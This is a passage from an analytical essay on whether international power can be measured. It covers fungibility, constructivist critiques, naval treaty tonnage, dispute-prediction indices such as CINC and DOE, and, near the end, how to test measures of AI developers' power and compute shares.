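Art seems right that force affects many issues, but this doesn't provide the exchange rate needed to add up different kinds of power. Suppose an ally cuts its tariffs by five percentage points to keep 10,000 foreign troops on its soil. The deal sets an exchange rate between troops and tariffs, but only for those two governments at that moment. An ally with friendlier neighbours might offer nothing for the same troops. Such deals are barter, and each could set a different rate.

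Art also insisted that leaders sometimes get a rough sense of each other's capabilities even without a clean measure, and that it would be absurd to deny this. Guzzini answers that such estimates guide bargaining only if the leaders agree on what to count, which makes the measure a convention. Art's point still has some force, since leaders do make such judgements and sometimes agree. How much we can conclude from those judgements depends on how precise they are.

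### What partial fungibility would allow

Suppose that resources are fungible to a degree, so that owners can convert one into another but lose something on the way. The actors A, B and C from the first section hold 60%, 30% and 10% of resource X, and 20%, 40% and 40% of resource Y. Assume that anyone can convert X into Y, or Y into X, but loses half in doing so. One point of X then brings in half a point of Y, so it is worth at least that much. One point of Y brings in half a point of X, so a point of X is worth at most two points of Y. Any rate between these limits is defensible:

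| One point of X is worth | A's share of the total (%) | B's share (%) | C's share (%) | Concentration (HHI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point of Y | 33.3 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 3,356 |
| One point of Y | 40.0 | 35.0 | 25.0 | 3,450 |
| Two points of Y | 46.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 3,689 |

A is ahead of C at every rate within the limits. This improves on ranking by dominance, which couldn't compare the two because C has more Y. B is also ahead of C at every rate within the limits. But A is ahead of B at some of these rates and behind at others, so we still can't rank them against each other.

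Shares are much less reliable. A's share could be anywhere from a third to nearly half of the total, a range too wide to reveal a gain of a few points from one year to the next. Concentration would also appear to rise by a tenth if an analyst switched from the lowest rate to the highest, although nobody had gained or lost anything. Partial fungibility can therefore support a rough, incomplete ordering, but not a precise share.

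Even this assumes that the limits are the same for everyone. If A can make credible threats and B can't, A may lose much less than half when it converts military strength into trade concessions. The calculation would then need separate limits for each actor, and probably for each pair of actors.

Even if analysts could measure every relationship exactly, shares of power would have a further problem, because one actor can gain power without another losing it. Parsons had accused earlier scholars of treating power as a fixed quantity, so that one actor can gain only what others lose. Baldwin replied that Dahl's definition does not imply this. If Crusoe handcuffs himself to Friday, each gains more control over the other's movements.

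Suppose the handcuffs raise each man's power over the other, Dahl's *M*, from 0.1 to 0.6. Each now has much more power over the other but still has half of the total, so reporting only their shares would miss the change. The same could happen with a government and its main supplier of computing power if each came to depend more on the other.

### Measuring one issue area at a time

Baldwin concluded in *Power Analysis and World Politics* that the lack of a common denominator is a real-world constraint that analysts must accept, not a problem of method for them to solve. He recommended stating who is trying to get whom to do what before counting anything. An architect can't say whether there are enough materials without knowing whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral. Similarly, a country that fails despite large resources may have had resources suited to a different task.

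This doesn't require a separate study for every pair of states and every dispute. Baldwin quotes the political geographers Harold and Margaret Sprout, who pointed out that most of the millions of possible combinations are too remote to study. An analyst can concentrate on the few that are likely to shape events and whose outcome isn't obvious.

Kitchen turns this into a method for governments. He divides power into issue areas by the aspect of another state's behaviour that a government wants to affect, and asks four questions about each area.

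The first question is what causal theory connects the figures to power. An analyst has to explain how well the indicator measures the resource, and what its holder can do with that resource, to whom, at what cost and with what risks. For a count of warships, this means saying how many could put to sea and what a government could achieve by sending them.

Kitchen then asks what kind of advantage matters. In some areas the leader takes nearly everything, so rank matters. In others, the size of the gap or the distance from the leader matters. Geography, institutions and chokepoints can make a small holding very valuable.

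The statistic should follow from that answer. Depending on the area, it might be a total, a share of the world total, a figure per person, or a composite of several indicators.

His last question is whether the data are good. Military spending, for instance, is an input to military capability, but cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corruption all raise it without adding any capability. One year's budget also omits the weapons a state bought earlier.

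The revision that raised Nigeria's GDP by 89% shows why this question matters even where everything has a price. Three economies of equal size have an HHI of 3,333. If statisticians revise the GDP of one upwards by 89%, its share rises from a third to 49% and the HHI rises to about 3,680. A reader who saw only the index would conclude that economic power had become more concentrated.

Kitchen's account of concentration is also broader than a formula for shares. He calls power in an area concentrated when one actor, or a few, can bring significant weight to bear on many others or on the most important ones. That weight can come from quantity, as with the United States, which has more military aircraft than the next five countries combined. It can also come from better technology, as with China's lead in ultra-high-voltage electricity transmission, or from a position in a network, as with the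 dollar and American-regulated banks in global payments. An HHI would easily reflect the number of aircraft but could miss the banks' position, because their power comes from how many payments depend on them.

The opposite is dispersion, in which no actor stands out in its ability to affect the others, even if their holdings are very unequal. Institutions can make dispersion more likely by reducing the effect of those inequalities. For example, a voting rule might give small members a veto.

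Kitchen recommends using simulation to judge whether a particular government will give way, which neither concentration nor dispersion shows. Simulation includes war games, exercises in which a team plays the opponent, and stress tests. Participants work through a specified dispute while analysts watch which resources they are prepared to use and how the other side reacts. Repeated rounds can show the effect of commitment, since a stronger actor may win once and lose interest while a weaker one keeps trying. A simulation can also show what an actor loses by using an advantage. American financial sanctions, for example, have led other countries to call for payment systems that avoid the dollar.

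Simulations come closer than resource counts to answering Dahl's question of what B would do if A acted. But they produce judgements about how people behave and why, which cannot be added up, and the participants are not the leaders who would face the real dispute. Simulations seem best suited to finding where a count of resources is likely to mislead.

### Weights inside an issue area

The weighting problem also arises within most issue areas, though often in a milder form. Kitchen says an area should contain things that are fairly similar and can replace one another. He thinks adding them up works best for economic, financial and technological questions, where most components have a price. He sees no obvious way to combine naval, land, space and cyber forces into one figure without estimating what kinds of military encounter to expect, and those estimates serve as weights.

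Prices don't fully solve the problem either, since they show what buyers pay for something, not how much power it gives the seller. A factory that makes $1 billion of goods a year may be unable to run without a part that costs $1 million. The part's only supplier has a tiny share of the industry's sales, but it may be able to stop production.

Sometimes components should not be added at all. Kitchen allows for composites whose components are each necessary but not sufficient. Suppose that running a data centre takes one unit of chips and one unit of electricity, and that neither can replace the other. A has 80 units of chips and 20 of electricity, and B has 40 of each. A leads by 100 to 80 on the sum, and also leads on an equal-weight average, but A can run only 20 data centres while B can run 40. The correct formula here is the minimum of the two components, because the scarcer one limits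 how many data centres can run.

This example also suggests why narrow issue areas are easier to measure. If the task is running data centres, engineers can work out how chips and electricity combine, so nobody has to choose the weights arbitrarily. There is no comparable fact to determine the weights for "technological power". Narrowing the area replaces some arbitrary choices with facts that people can check, but it produces more measures and leaves open how they relate to one another.

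Guzzini thinks the main drawback of the relational view is that, with enough separate analyses, nobody may be able to say who governs overall. The drawback is real but limited, because analysts can still rank one actor above another if it is at least as powerful in every area and more powerful in at least one. If an actor gains in three areas and loses in two, the analyst can report all five results, but must judge which areas matter more to reach an overall verdict.

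## The constructivist case that measures of power are agreed, not discovered

In his 1969 inaugural lecture at the University of Zürich, *Vom Mass der Macht* ("On the Measure of Power"), the Swiss political scientist Daniel Frei argued that nobody can measure power objectively, because it is a matter of perception. He also thought that politics could have no equivalent of money to serve as a common unit. He proposed that governments instead agree on proxies for power, a kind of status symbol that everyone would accept as showing how states ranked. According to Guzzini, Frei expected that states would then no longer have to fight to find out which was stronger, and that peace would cease to be a problem.

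Frei wanted scholars to study when governments had reached such an agreement in the past and what had made it possible, not to produce one themselves. This is a sensible research programme, but his claim about peace is too strong. Agreement about who is stronger prevents only the wars that start because both sides expect to win. A weaker state may still fight for something it cares about more, as North Vietnam did. Agreement that one state is slowly falling behind may even give that state a reason to attack soon.

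### Two separate claims

Guzzini took Frei's lecture as the starting point for his own inaugural lecture at Uppsala in 2006. He is a constructivist, so he thinks much of the social world exists because people share beliefs about it. A banknote, for example, is money only as long as people accept it, and they may stop accepting it during hyperinflation. Guzzini thinks accepted measures of power also depend on agreement. He writes that diplomats "must agree first on what counts before they can start counting".

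He makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that no objective measure of power exists. One reason is that power resources are not very fungible, as Baldwin had argued. The other reason is *legitimacy*, people's acceptance that someone has a right to give them orders.

Legitimacy changes how much power a resource gives. Police officers whose authority people accept may not need guns at all, while officers whose authority people reject may have to shoot, which can reduce acceptance further each time. A count of guns would rank the second force as more powerful. Similarly, Luxembourg does not fear France's nuclear missiles. The German sociologist Max Weber thought that the bare ability to impose one's will (*Macht*) was too shapeless a concept to explain political order, so he studied rule that rests on a claim to legitimacy (*Herrschaft*) instead.

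Legitimacy affects how much other resources are worth, so it would be a mistake to survey people about legitimacy and add the result to an index as one more indicator. Suppose a government can send 100,000 soldiers abroad only through a neighbour's territory, and the neighbour will open its border only for a war it considers lawful. The same soldiers may have a large effect on the war or none, depending on the neighbour's judgment, and another neighbour might judge the same war differently.

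An analyst could still find out what one neighbour thinks about one use of force. The argument from legitimacy is therefore a strong objection to calculating a total for power, but a much weaker one to measuring power within a single relationship.

The second claim, that a shared definition of power has political effects, is distinctively constructivist. Little of the first claim is, since Baldwin reached almost the same conclusion and also held that a resource's worth depends on the values of the people it is used on.

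Guzzini's main reason is that power implies responsibility. If a central bank could have stopped a banking panic, people will ask its governor to explain why it didn't, but a panic that nobody could have stopped is a misfortune. In *The concept of power* (2005), Guzzini argues that to attribute power to someone is to "politicise" an issue, because the public can then demand that they justify what they did. He also argues that power has no neutral, descriptive meaning, because every definition depends on some theory.

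Attributing an outcome to luck has the opposite effect, because nobody has to justify being lucky. Dowding used the term "systematic luck" for benefits that regularly come to people because of their position in society, and refused to call these benefits power. Guzzini objects that the label hides the everyday behaviour that keeps such people in their position. He argues that the choice of word affects what people think they can change, not that everyone who benefits from a system controls it.

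Guzzini also draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who described a "looping effect" in which people respond to how others classify them. Unlike a stone, a government can respond to what others call it. One labeled a "failed state" may come to see itself differently, and the label can help other governments justify an intervention. For measures, we can call this a *reflexive effect*, a change in the thing measured that happens because people accept and act on the measure.

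Evidence that measures of power have reflexive effects, Guzzini's second claim, is not evidence for his first, that the measures are merely conventions. Someone who reads a thermometer may turn on the heating and change the temperature, but the first reading could still have been correct.

### American decline and American primacy

Guzzini illustrates the second claim with two debates about American power. The first began when many observers thought the United States was in decline. It had stopped upholding the international system of fixed exchange rates, and a common explanation was that it was willing to uphold the system but no longer able to.

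Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, rejected this explanation in the late 1980s. She thought American interests had changed more than American power had. Her concept of *structural power* covers the ability to shape the arrangements within which others must act, such as the currencies they borrow in. On this measure, the United States had not declined in several important areas, so it could not use weakness as an excuse.

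Strange also counted unintended effects. If the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raises interest rates to control inflation at home, it may hurt debtors abroad, and Strange's definition treats that harm as an effect of American power. Once officials know about the harm, others can ask why if they fail to take it into account the next time.

Her definition helps assign responsibility but makes power harder to measure. An analyst would have to count every important effect of American policy on anyone, even those that American officials can neither predict nor control. Guzzini himself warns that wide concepts of power can make action seem possible when it may not be. Narrow concepts have the opposite fault of leaving nobody responsible for avoidable harm.

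In the second argument, around the time of the 11 September 2001 attacks and the Iraq war, neoconservative writers stressed that no other state came close to the United States in power. They inferred that it had a special responsibility for world order, which could require it to intervene alone or strike first, and that rules for ordinary states could not always apply to it. Guzzini points out that failure would not count against this reasoning. If an intervention did not bring order, the United States would still be the only country able to try, so by the same logic it should try again.

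Other writers emphasised *soft power*, the ability to attract others instead of coercing them, and worried that the United States was losing it. Their view supported a more cautious foreign policy that paid attention to what other countries considered legitimate. Strange had argued that the United States was very powerful in order to hold it to account, while the neoconservatives made a similar claim to excuse it from ordinary rules. We therefore can't predict a measure's political effect just from knowing that it attributes a lot of power to someone.

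These cases show that people choose definitions of power with policy in mind, but they are weaker evidence that the definitions change policy. The neoconservatives may have wanted to intervene anyway and stressed American primacy because it helped their case. A better test would be a country whose accepted measure of power changed while its resources and aims stayed the same. Guzzini accepts that a definition's effects depend on people adopting it.

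*A genealogy of the balance of power* gives him some broader historical support. The thesis follows the concept from England through Germany to the United States, and finds that supposed shifts in the balance have depended more on how people used the concept than on material assessments alone.

### From counting people to counting warships

Frei wanted to know when governments had agreed on a measure, and the Congress of Vienna of 1814–15 is an early example. The victors of the Napoleonic Wars had to redraw the map of Europe, and for a time their dispute over territory threatened to split the alliance. *Whose balance?* (Müller and Albert, 2020) describes how the powers brought France into the negotiations and set up a Statistical Commission to compile figures on the territories and populations at stake. The powers then reached a settlement.

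Hacking (2020) reports in *Public Amateurs, Secret Bureaucrats* that the philosopher Leibniz had already in the seventeenth century considered population the true measure of a state's power. A population count gives negotiators a number they can add up and divide. But it treats every inhabitant as equal, so a rich trading city counts for no more than a poor rural district with the same number of people.

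The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a more precise example. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy wanted to avoid another naval arms race, so they agreed how much *capital ship* tonnage each could have. Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers, the largest gun-armed warships. The treaty set these totals:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the total | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
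|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 30.6% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 30.6% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 18.4% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 10.2% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 10.2% | 60,000 |

The five governments had made a ratio scale by treaty, though only for capital ships. On that scale, the HHI for permitted capital ships was about 2,420.

They also had to agree on what counted towards a ship's tonnage. The treaty used *standard displacement*, the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel. The American cruiser *Pensacola* displaced about 9,100 tons by this rule and 11,500 fully loaded. Leaving out fuel helped navies whose ships had to cross oceans, because those ships could carry more of it without using up the navy's allowance.

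The totals left out a great deal, including training, the quality of guns, and bases. Bases mattered so much to Japan that it accepted the 5:5:3 ratio with the United States and Britain only after both agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The negotiators had in effect traded tonnage against fortifications, because a fleet is less useful far from a secure base, and the promise therefore made Japan's 315,000 tons worth more.

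Where the ships were stationed also mattered. If the United States kept two fifths of its tonnage in the Atlantic, it would have 315,000 tons left for the Pacific, exactly Japan's total. The ratio of 5 to 3 therefore applied to the two navies' total tonnage, and the ratio in a particular war could be quite different.

The treaty soon changed the navies it measured. The United States stopped work on the battleship *Washington* and sank the unfinished hull as a target in 1924. New battleships could displace no more than 35,000 tons, so designers looked for ways to save weight. Britain's *Nelson* had all nine main guns in front of the bridge, which shortened the section that needed the heaviest armour.

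Cruisers show the reflexive effect most clearly. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many a navy could have. All five navies then built cruisers at or near the maximum size, so the limit became a target and competition moved to ships that the treaty's totals did not include. *Pensacola* carried ten 8-inch guns but had thin armour, because its designers saved weight so carefully that the ship came out about 900 tons below the limit. A conference in Geneva failed to solve the problem of cruiser numbers in 1927, but Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit total cruiser tonnage in London in 1930.

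Tonnage had the advantage that officials could define it and, to some extent, check it. *On the Concept of Power* (Parietti, 2015) quotes Guzzini's warning that scholars who pick the easily measured aspects of a concept may miss the most significant ones. Diplomats take the same risk with better reason, since a treaty is of little use if nobody can tell whether the parties are keeping it.

Some Japanese naval officers supported the treaty and others thought it unfair. The opponents eventually won, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

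The Vienna and Washington cases only partly support the realist reply that diplomats have repeatedly found a measure of power. Diplomats agreed on the number of people in disputed territories at Vienna and the weight of certain ships at Washington, but neither measures overall power. They have never based an arms control treaty on CINC. Balance-of-power theory depends on a measure of overall power, so these agreements support it less than they seem to.

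### Agreed but not arbitrary

Even if measures of power are conventions, some can be better than others. The choice between driving on the left and driving on the right is arbitrary because either works equally well if everyone does it, but the choice to compare navies by tonnage was not. A navy with more tonnage could generally put more guns and armour to sea, whatever diplomats believed. If the diplomats had chosen to count admirals instead, the ratio would have had little to do with who could win a battle, and governments would soon have noticed.

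Tonnage was still an imperfect guide, as people knew well before 1922. Scientific American's *What Constitutes Naval Strength?* (1907) observed that Japan's warships carried many heavy guns for their displacement and attributed this to lessons from Japan's recent war. So two fleets of equal tonnage could differ in firepower. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Bigger Fleets Win* supports paying attention to quantity too, arguing that between nearly equal navies, numbers and the ability to replace losses beat better technology. Facts like these can make one convention better than another for a given purpose, even if they don't single out the best one.

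Similarly, Müller and Albert deny that objective measures of power exist, but accept that analysts can tell plausible interpretations from implausible ones. Several interpretations are usually plausible, and governments tend to prefer those that suit their own forces and aims.

They study two Cold War disputes, one over conventional forces and one over nuclear weapons in Europe. In the nuclear dispute, which peaked in the early 1980s, a Soviet official counted 1,031 missiles and bombers for NATO and 1,055 for the Soviet Union. American officials objected to the Soviet counting rules and counted 924 for NATO and 2,480 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet share of the total was therefore 51% by the Soviet count and 73% by the American count.

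Part of this dispute was about what to count in the balance. The Soviet Union wanted to include British and French weapons, as well as aircraft that could carry nuclear bombs, while the United States wanted to negotiate only about certain land-based missiles. Inspection could not have settled this disagreement. But Soviet officials later admitted that they had also manipulated their published figures to make the two sides look equal, and those figures would have been false under any counting rule. So even if the choice of what to count is a convention, the count itself can be wrong.

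Guzzini suggests that debates about where power "really" lies would be pointless if power were measurable. This doesn't follow. People argue about inflation figures too, partly because prices are hard to summarise and partly because wages and pensions depend on the result. In general, people may argue about a measure because its effects matter, because it is hard to construct, or because somebody is lying about the data.

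NATO members had a similar dispute among themselves over how long the alliance could withstand an attack without using nuclear weapons. In 1973 the United States said at least 60 days, while NATO's military command in Europe expected a collapse within days. The United States, Britain and West Germany then compared and gradually harmonised their war-game models. By 1977 the American simulations predicted that NATO could hold out for 14 to 16 days, and the British and West German ones less than a week. The estimates had converged, mostly because the American one fell. It's hard to know how much of this was learning and how much was compromise, because the war never happened.

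The Cold War also tested Frei's hope that agreement on a measure would bring peace. Müller and Albert find that arms control talks at first made disputes about the balance worse, because each side had to state exactly what it wanted to count. Talks about conventional forces in central Europe began in 1973 and stalled for years over what to count. The breakthroughs came with a 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and a 1990 treaty on conventional forces.

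The 1990 treaty avoided the weighting problem by giving each alliance the same limits of 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Because the limits were equal in every category, nobody had to decide how many tanks were worth one aircraft. The negotiators still had to choose the categories. NATO agreed to include combat aircraft, and the Eastern side stopped insisting on including naval forces, which therefore had a weight of zero.

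These agreements followed a change in Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to end the arms race and had economic reasons to do so. Müller and Albert reply, fairly, that economic weakness doesn't explain why the two sides settled on these particular definitions. But the timing suggests that a shared measure resulted at least partly from better relations. Frei's hope seems most realistic for governments that already want a settlement and need a way to write it down.

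Many researchers look for errors in measures of power by comparing what governments believed before a war with how it ended. Müller and Albert object that this works only in retrospect, when the value of each resource may have changed. A war also tests the forces of particular opponents in a particular place, so its outcome can refute a prediction about that war much more easily than a general ranking of power.

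Aircraft carriers had made battleship tonnage a poor guide to naval power by 1941, though it was a much better one in 1922, when the Washington treaty classed all existing carriers as experimental. The treaty allowed some navies to convert capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*. In December 1941 both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor, where aircraft sank or damaged all eight American battleships present.

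## How well power indices predict the outcomes of disputes

Realists can accept that power has no natural unit and that CINC and its rivals are conventions, and still defend a measure because it predicts the outcomes of disputes between states. If the side with the higher score usually wins, the score carries information about power.

This is a sensible standard, but anyone who can adjust enough weights after the fact can easily "predict" past wars. Douglas and Magnus explain in *State of the field* that philosophers of science disagree about how much more a successful forecast of something unexpected is worth than a good fit to known facts. For measures of power, there is a practical reason to prefer forecasts. A formula that merely fits the accidents of old wars will do badly in an *out-of-sample* test, which uses disputes that played no part in choosing the formula's weights.

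### A score learned from disputes

The usual predictor in this research is the *capability ratio*, which is one state's CINC score divided by the sum of both states' scores. In 2007 China's ratio against the United States was 0.199 / (0.199 + 0.142), or 0.58, and the American ratio against India was 0.66. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that this ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

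Kenkel and Carroll then used machine learning to build a replacement for CINC from the same data, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score. According to their *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, they first filled gaps in the data by multiple imputation, which produces several complete versions of the data with different plausible values in the gaps, to reflect the uncertainty about the missing values. They trained an ensemble, a set of models whose forecasts are combined, on those versions and used it to make predictions. The ensemble takes each component of CINC as a separate predictor, and the score is the probability that state A would win if it fought state B, according to *The Balance of Power and War*.

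CINC assigns fixed values to a soldier and a tonne of steel without using data on disputes. The ensemble estimates their values from the outcomes of disputes and allows those values to vary. For example, a large army might help a lot when there is industry to supply it and very little otherwise, which a weighted average cannot represent.

Carroll and Kenkel report that the DOE score predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio. That sounds like a triumph, but the ratio had set a very low bar. One common way to grade such forecasts is *log loss*. If a forecast gave probability *p* to the outcome that occurred, its loss is −ln *p*, so a confident forecast that turns out wrong costs a great deal. One averages the loss over all disputes and compares it with the loss from simply quoting how often each outcome occurs:

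Reduction in loss = 1 − (average loss of the forecast / average loss of the base rates)

Most militarised disputes end without a clear winner, so the base rates are already a fair guide. Suppose that 80% end in stalemate and each side wins 10%. The average loss from quoting those rates is 0.639. Here is what various reductions would amount to (the probability in the last column is a geometric mean):

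| Reduction in loss | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 53% |
| 1% | 0.633 | 53% |
| 10% | 0.575 | 56% |
| 20% | 0.511 | 60% |

The third row is a tenfold improvement on the second, yet the forecaster would still be surprised almost as often. These figures are invented, not Carroll and Kenkel's, but they illustrate how a tenfold improvement can still leave forecasts inaccurate.

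Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Arms* that missing values and measurement error in military spending data threaten the validity of existing findings. Such errors can't fully explain the capability ratio's failure, because the DOE score predicts better using the same underlying data. Much of the trouble must lie in how CINC combines its components, as critics of its equal weights had suspected.

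Switching measures can also change what researchers conclude. Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study by William Reed and colleagues on how conflict depends on the distribution of power and of benefits from existing arrangements. With DOE scores, conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least had a preponderance of power, contrary to the original conclusions. They also repeated 18 other studies that controlled for power in analyzing pairs of states. DOE scores usually improved the fit, both to the data used in estimation and to data left out of it.

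*The Balance of Power and War* argues that the choice of measure matters less, because the common measures are all strongly correlated and swapping one for another is unlikely to make a massive difference. Both views can be right. Almost any measure puts the United States far above Luxembourg, and gaps like that produce high correlations across the whole set of countries. The measures can still rank states of similar strength differently, and those are the cases people argue over.

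### Whether the odds of winning form a scale

A DOE score describes a pair of states, and it isn't obvious that these scores can be converted into a number for each state, which is what realists wanted.

Statisticians who rate chess players face a similar problem and often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each player a strength *s* and assumes that

P(A beats B) = *s*ₐ / (*s*ₐ + *s*ᵦ)

The capability ratio has this form, with CINC scores as the strengths. The assumption is testable because it requires odds to multiply. Leaving stalemates aside, if A beats B twice for every loss and B beats C three times for every loss, then A should beat C six times for every loss. If disputes between states followed this pattern, power in militarised disputes would have a ratio scale, and the realists would be right about much of the question.

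The DOE score need not rank states consistently. A flexible model could favour state A over B, B over C and C over A, perhaps because C's resources suit a fight with A and nobody else. The three states could then not be ranked, let alone placed on a scale. The gain in accuracy therefore supports the realist only to the extent that it comes from better weights, rather than from dropping the assumption that each state has one strength.

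Claims about concentration need strengths that can be added, which a ratio scale alone does not guarantee. *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size*, a summary of a 2025 article by Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay, gives a reason to doubt that they can be. The two political scientists challenge the idea that a coalition is as strong as the sum of its members' capabilities, because partners may leave the effort to each other or compete among themselves. Their model links bargaining in a crisis to performance in any fighting that follows, and they use observed outcomes to infer quantities that cannot be observed directly.

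Suppose two allies have 50 units of strength each and face a single state with 70. If each ally commits only 30 because it hopes the other will carry the burden, the coalition fights with 60 and is the weaker side, though it holds 100 of the 170 units. An analyst who adds up shares would miss that the same resources can be worth more when one actor holds them than when two do.

### Beckley's and Souva's measures

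Beckley similarly tested GDP multiplied by GDP per head and found that it predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than gross measures such as GDP and CINC. He also examined long rivalries in which gross measures overstated the eventual loser's power, including China's with Japan and the Soviet Union's with the United States. Substituting his measure in recent studies from leading journals improved the fit in most of them.

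That last comparison used the same data for estimation and testing, which would be a serious weakness in a flexible model. It matters less here because Beckley replaced one variable with another and had no weights to tune. But he chose the formula already knowing the two centuries of history it would be tested on, and China's defeats are among the best-known facts in that history. Future rivalries would be a fairer test, but they develop slowly.

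Beckley's theory does not determine how much GDP per head should count relative to GDP, but the outcomes of disputes could in principle settle this. One could try different exponents on GDP per head and keep the one that best predicts who wins. The estimate would be rough because great-power wars are rare. It might still show whether the United States or China is ahead, but not by how much.

Souva (2023), in *Material military power*, criticizes common measures for a different reason, their lack of *surface validity*. In his view, they don't look right to people who know the subject, because they concentrate on latent power and capture major weapon systems only indirectly. His measure covers 1865 to 2019 and is based mainly on naval, air and land weapons, nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles.

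How plausible a ranking looks is separate from how well it predicts outcomes. A ranking that matches expert opinion may only repeat the experts' mistakes, although one that puts China well ahead of the United States in 2007 does need explaining. Souva's approach has the advantage of a clear purpose. Counting warships and missiles makes sense for questions about fighting, and nobody is likely to use the result as a guide to trade negotiations.

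Measures based on weapons still leave a lot out. *The Deficiency of Disparity* (Steinback and Childs, 2023) examines the Russo-Japanese War, the recent war in Afghanistan and the war in Ukraine, and attributes the outmatched side's victory or stalemate in each to power projection, doctrine, geopolitical constraints and readiness. These wars were chosen because the weaker side did well, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. But they do suggest which variables are missing, and several of those depend on the opponent and the place.

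Distance is the easiest of these to measure. The *loss-of-strength gradient* is the idea that a state can use less force the farther from home it fights, and *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that studies which ignore it misjudge relative power. A score for each pair of states can include distance, which CINC could not, but each such improvement moves the measure further from a single number per state.

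### One kind of outcome

Carroll and Kenkel's result is good evidence that countable resources help predict who wins militarised disputes. Applying the learned weights to trade, persuasion or domestic politics would be a mistake, because nobody has fitted them to outcomes in those areas.

The weight given to a component of power can change in sign as well as size, depending on the outcome being predicted. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) found that states which invest disproportionately in seapower get more diplomatic recognition and can project force over greater distances, but also run a higher risk of starting disputes. They attribute the added risk partly to the mobility and stealth of naval forces, which make it harder for other states to judge the local balance of power and resolve. So a fleet might have a positive weight in a forecast of diplomatic recognition and a negative one in a forecast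 of whether a state will avoid disputes.

*The Balance of Power and War* finds that stronger states start more confrontations, although unequal pairs of states have fewer of them, and acknowledges that the author does not know why. Both findings can be true. Suppose each state in an equal pair has a 2% chance of starting a confrontation in a given year, while in an unequal pair the strong state has a 2.5% chance and the weak one 0.5%. The stronger state is more likely to start a confrontation, but the unequal pair has about a 3% chance of having one, compared with about 4% for the equal pair. The paper also finds that the balance of power changed the predicted chance of conflict by a negligible amount in both analyses. An index might therefore help somewhat in predicting who wins a conflict but be almost useless for predicting whether one occurs.

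Baldwin and other relational critics can accept all of this. A DOE score is specific to who is trying to defeat whom and by what kind of means, which is close to what Baldwin asked for. Suppose researchers built an equally good score for trade disputes, and it favoured B over A where the DOE score favoured A over B. Even if both scores were excellent forecasts, an analyst could not rank A and B overall without deciding how much war matters compared with trade.

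### The disputes that never happen

All these tests use disputes that occurred, which are not a random sample of conflicts of interest. A government that expects to lose badly will often give way before anyone threatens force, so its concession never enters the data.

Suppose a strong state makes 100 demands of much weaker ones. In 90 cases the weaker state yields at once. In the other 10 it resists, because its forces can hide in mountains or it cares far more about the issue, and it wins 5 times. The strong state gets its way 95 times out of 100. A researcher who sees only the 10 disputes would record a success rate of 50%, the same as between two equal states, and conclude that the balance of resources has no effect.

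Bargaining theory gives another reason to expect power indices to predict outcomes poorly. War is destructive, so two governments that agree on who would win have good reason to settle on terms that reflect the likely result. They are more likely to fight when they disagree about the odds, or when one can't trust the other to keep a bargain. Both governments know each other's steel output and troop numbers beforehand, and these have already influenced which disputes occur. Much of the remaining difference in outcomes comes from things the two governments couldn't see or wouldn't believe.

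This gives realists a partial defence of the capability ratio, which might predict the outcomes of disputes badly because it predicts well who will yield. But the same defence would excuse any index, however poor, so a realist who relies on it should be willing to test the index on demands, including those met without a fight. Even that test would miss the demands a government never made because it knew the answer or because the other side was already doing what it wanted.

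Selection also affects the DOE score when researchers apply it to pairs of states that have never had a dispute. The ensemble was trained on states that were willing to confront each other, so its forecasts for these other pairs are extrapolations. The score improved the fit in most of the 18 repeated studies, which suggests that the extrapolations have some value.

### What a test for AI would need

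A comparable test of a measure of power from AI would have to start with an outcome that two researchers could check and agree on, such as a legislature dropping a provision that an AI developer has publicly opposed. "Influence" is too vague. The researchers would then need cases in which the outcome happened and cases in which it didn't, involving developers that score high on the measure and developers that score low.

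Suppose researchers collected 200 provisions that AI developers had opposed and found that legislatures had dropped 160. Guessing "dropped" every time would be right 80% of the time, so predictions based on a developer's share of computing power would have to be right more often than that, preferably for provisions proposed after the researchers had fixed their formula. The researchers would also have to look for provisions that legislators never wrote down because they expected to lose. And they would have to allow for provisions that would have failed whatever the developer did, because a company could look powerful by opposing only unpopular bills, just as a senator could by guessing how the majority would vote and voting the same way.

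A measure of *concentration* is even harder to test, because it describes a whole group of companies or states. Two hundred provisions from one country in one year give 200 observations of individual companies' success but only one level of concentration. The researchers would need data from many countries or years with different levels of concentration, and an outcome that should depend on concentration, such as how often a government gets the terms it wants from its AI suppliers.

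## Shares of computing power

People tracking who is gaining power from AI often start by counting compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models competition between states on the stronger assumption that a country's total compute determines its national power in AI.

Compute is a popular measure partly because AI chips fill large buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat, which makes a big data centre hard to hide from satellites. The chips' makers also publish specifications and report revenue. The chips are expensive, and developers need them both to train a model and to run it for users. A chip that is busy with one company's work isn't available to another, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost.

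Compute also meets the requirements for a share, because operations per second have a true zero and the capacities of different data centres can be added together. "This company has 10% of the world's compute" is therefore a meaningful claim once readers know what is being counted and to whom it is attributed.

### The unit

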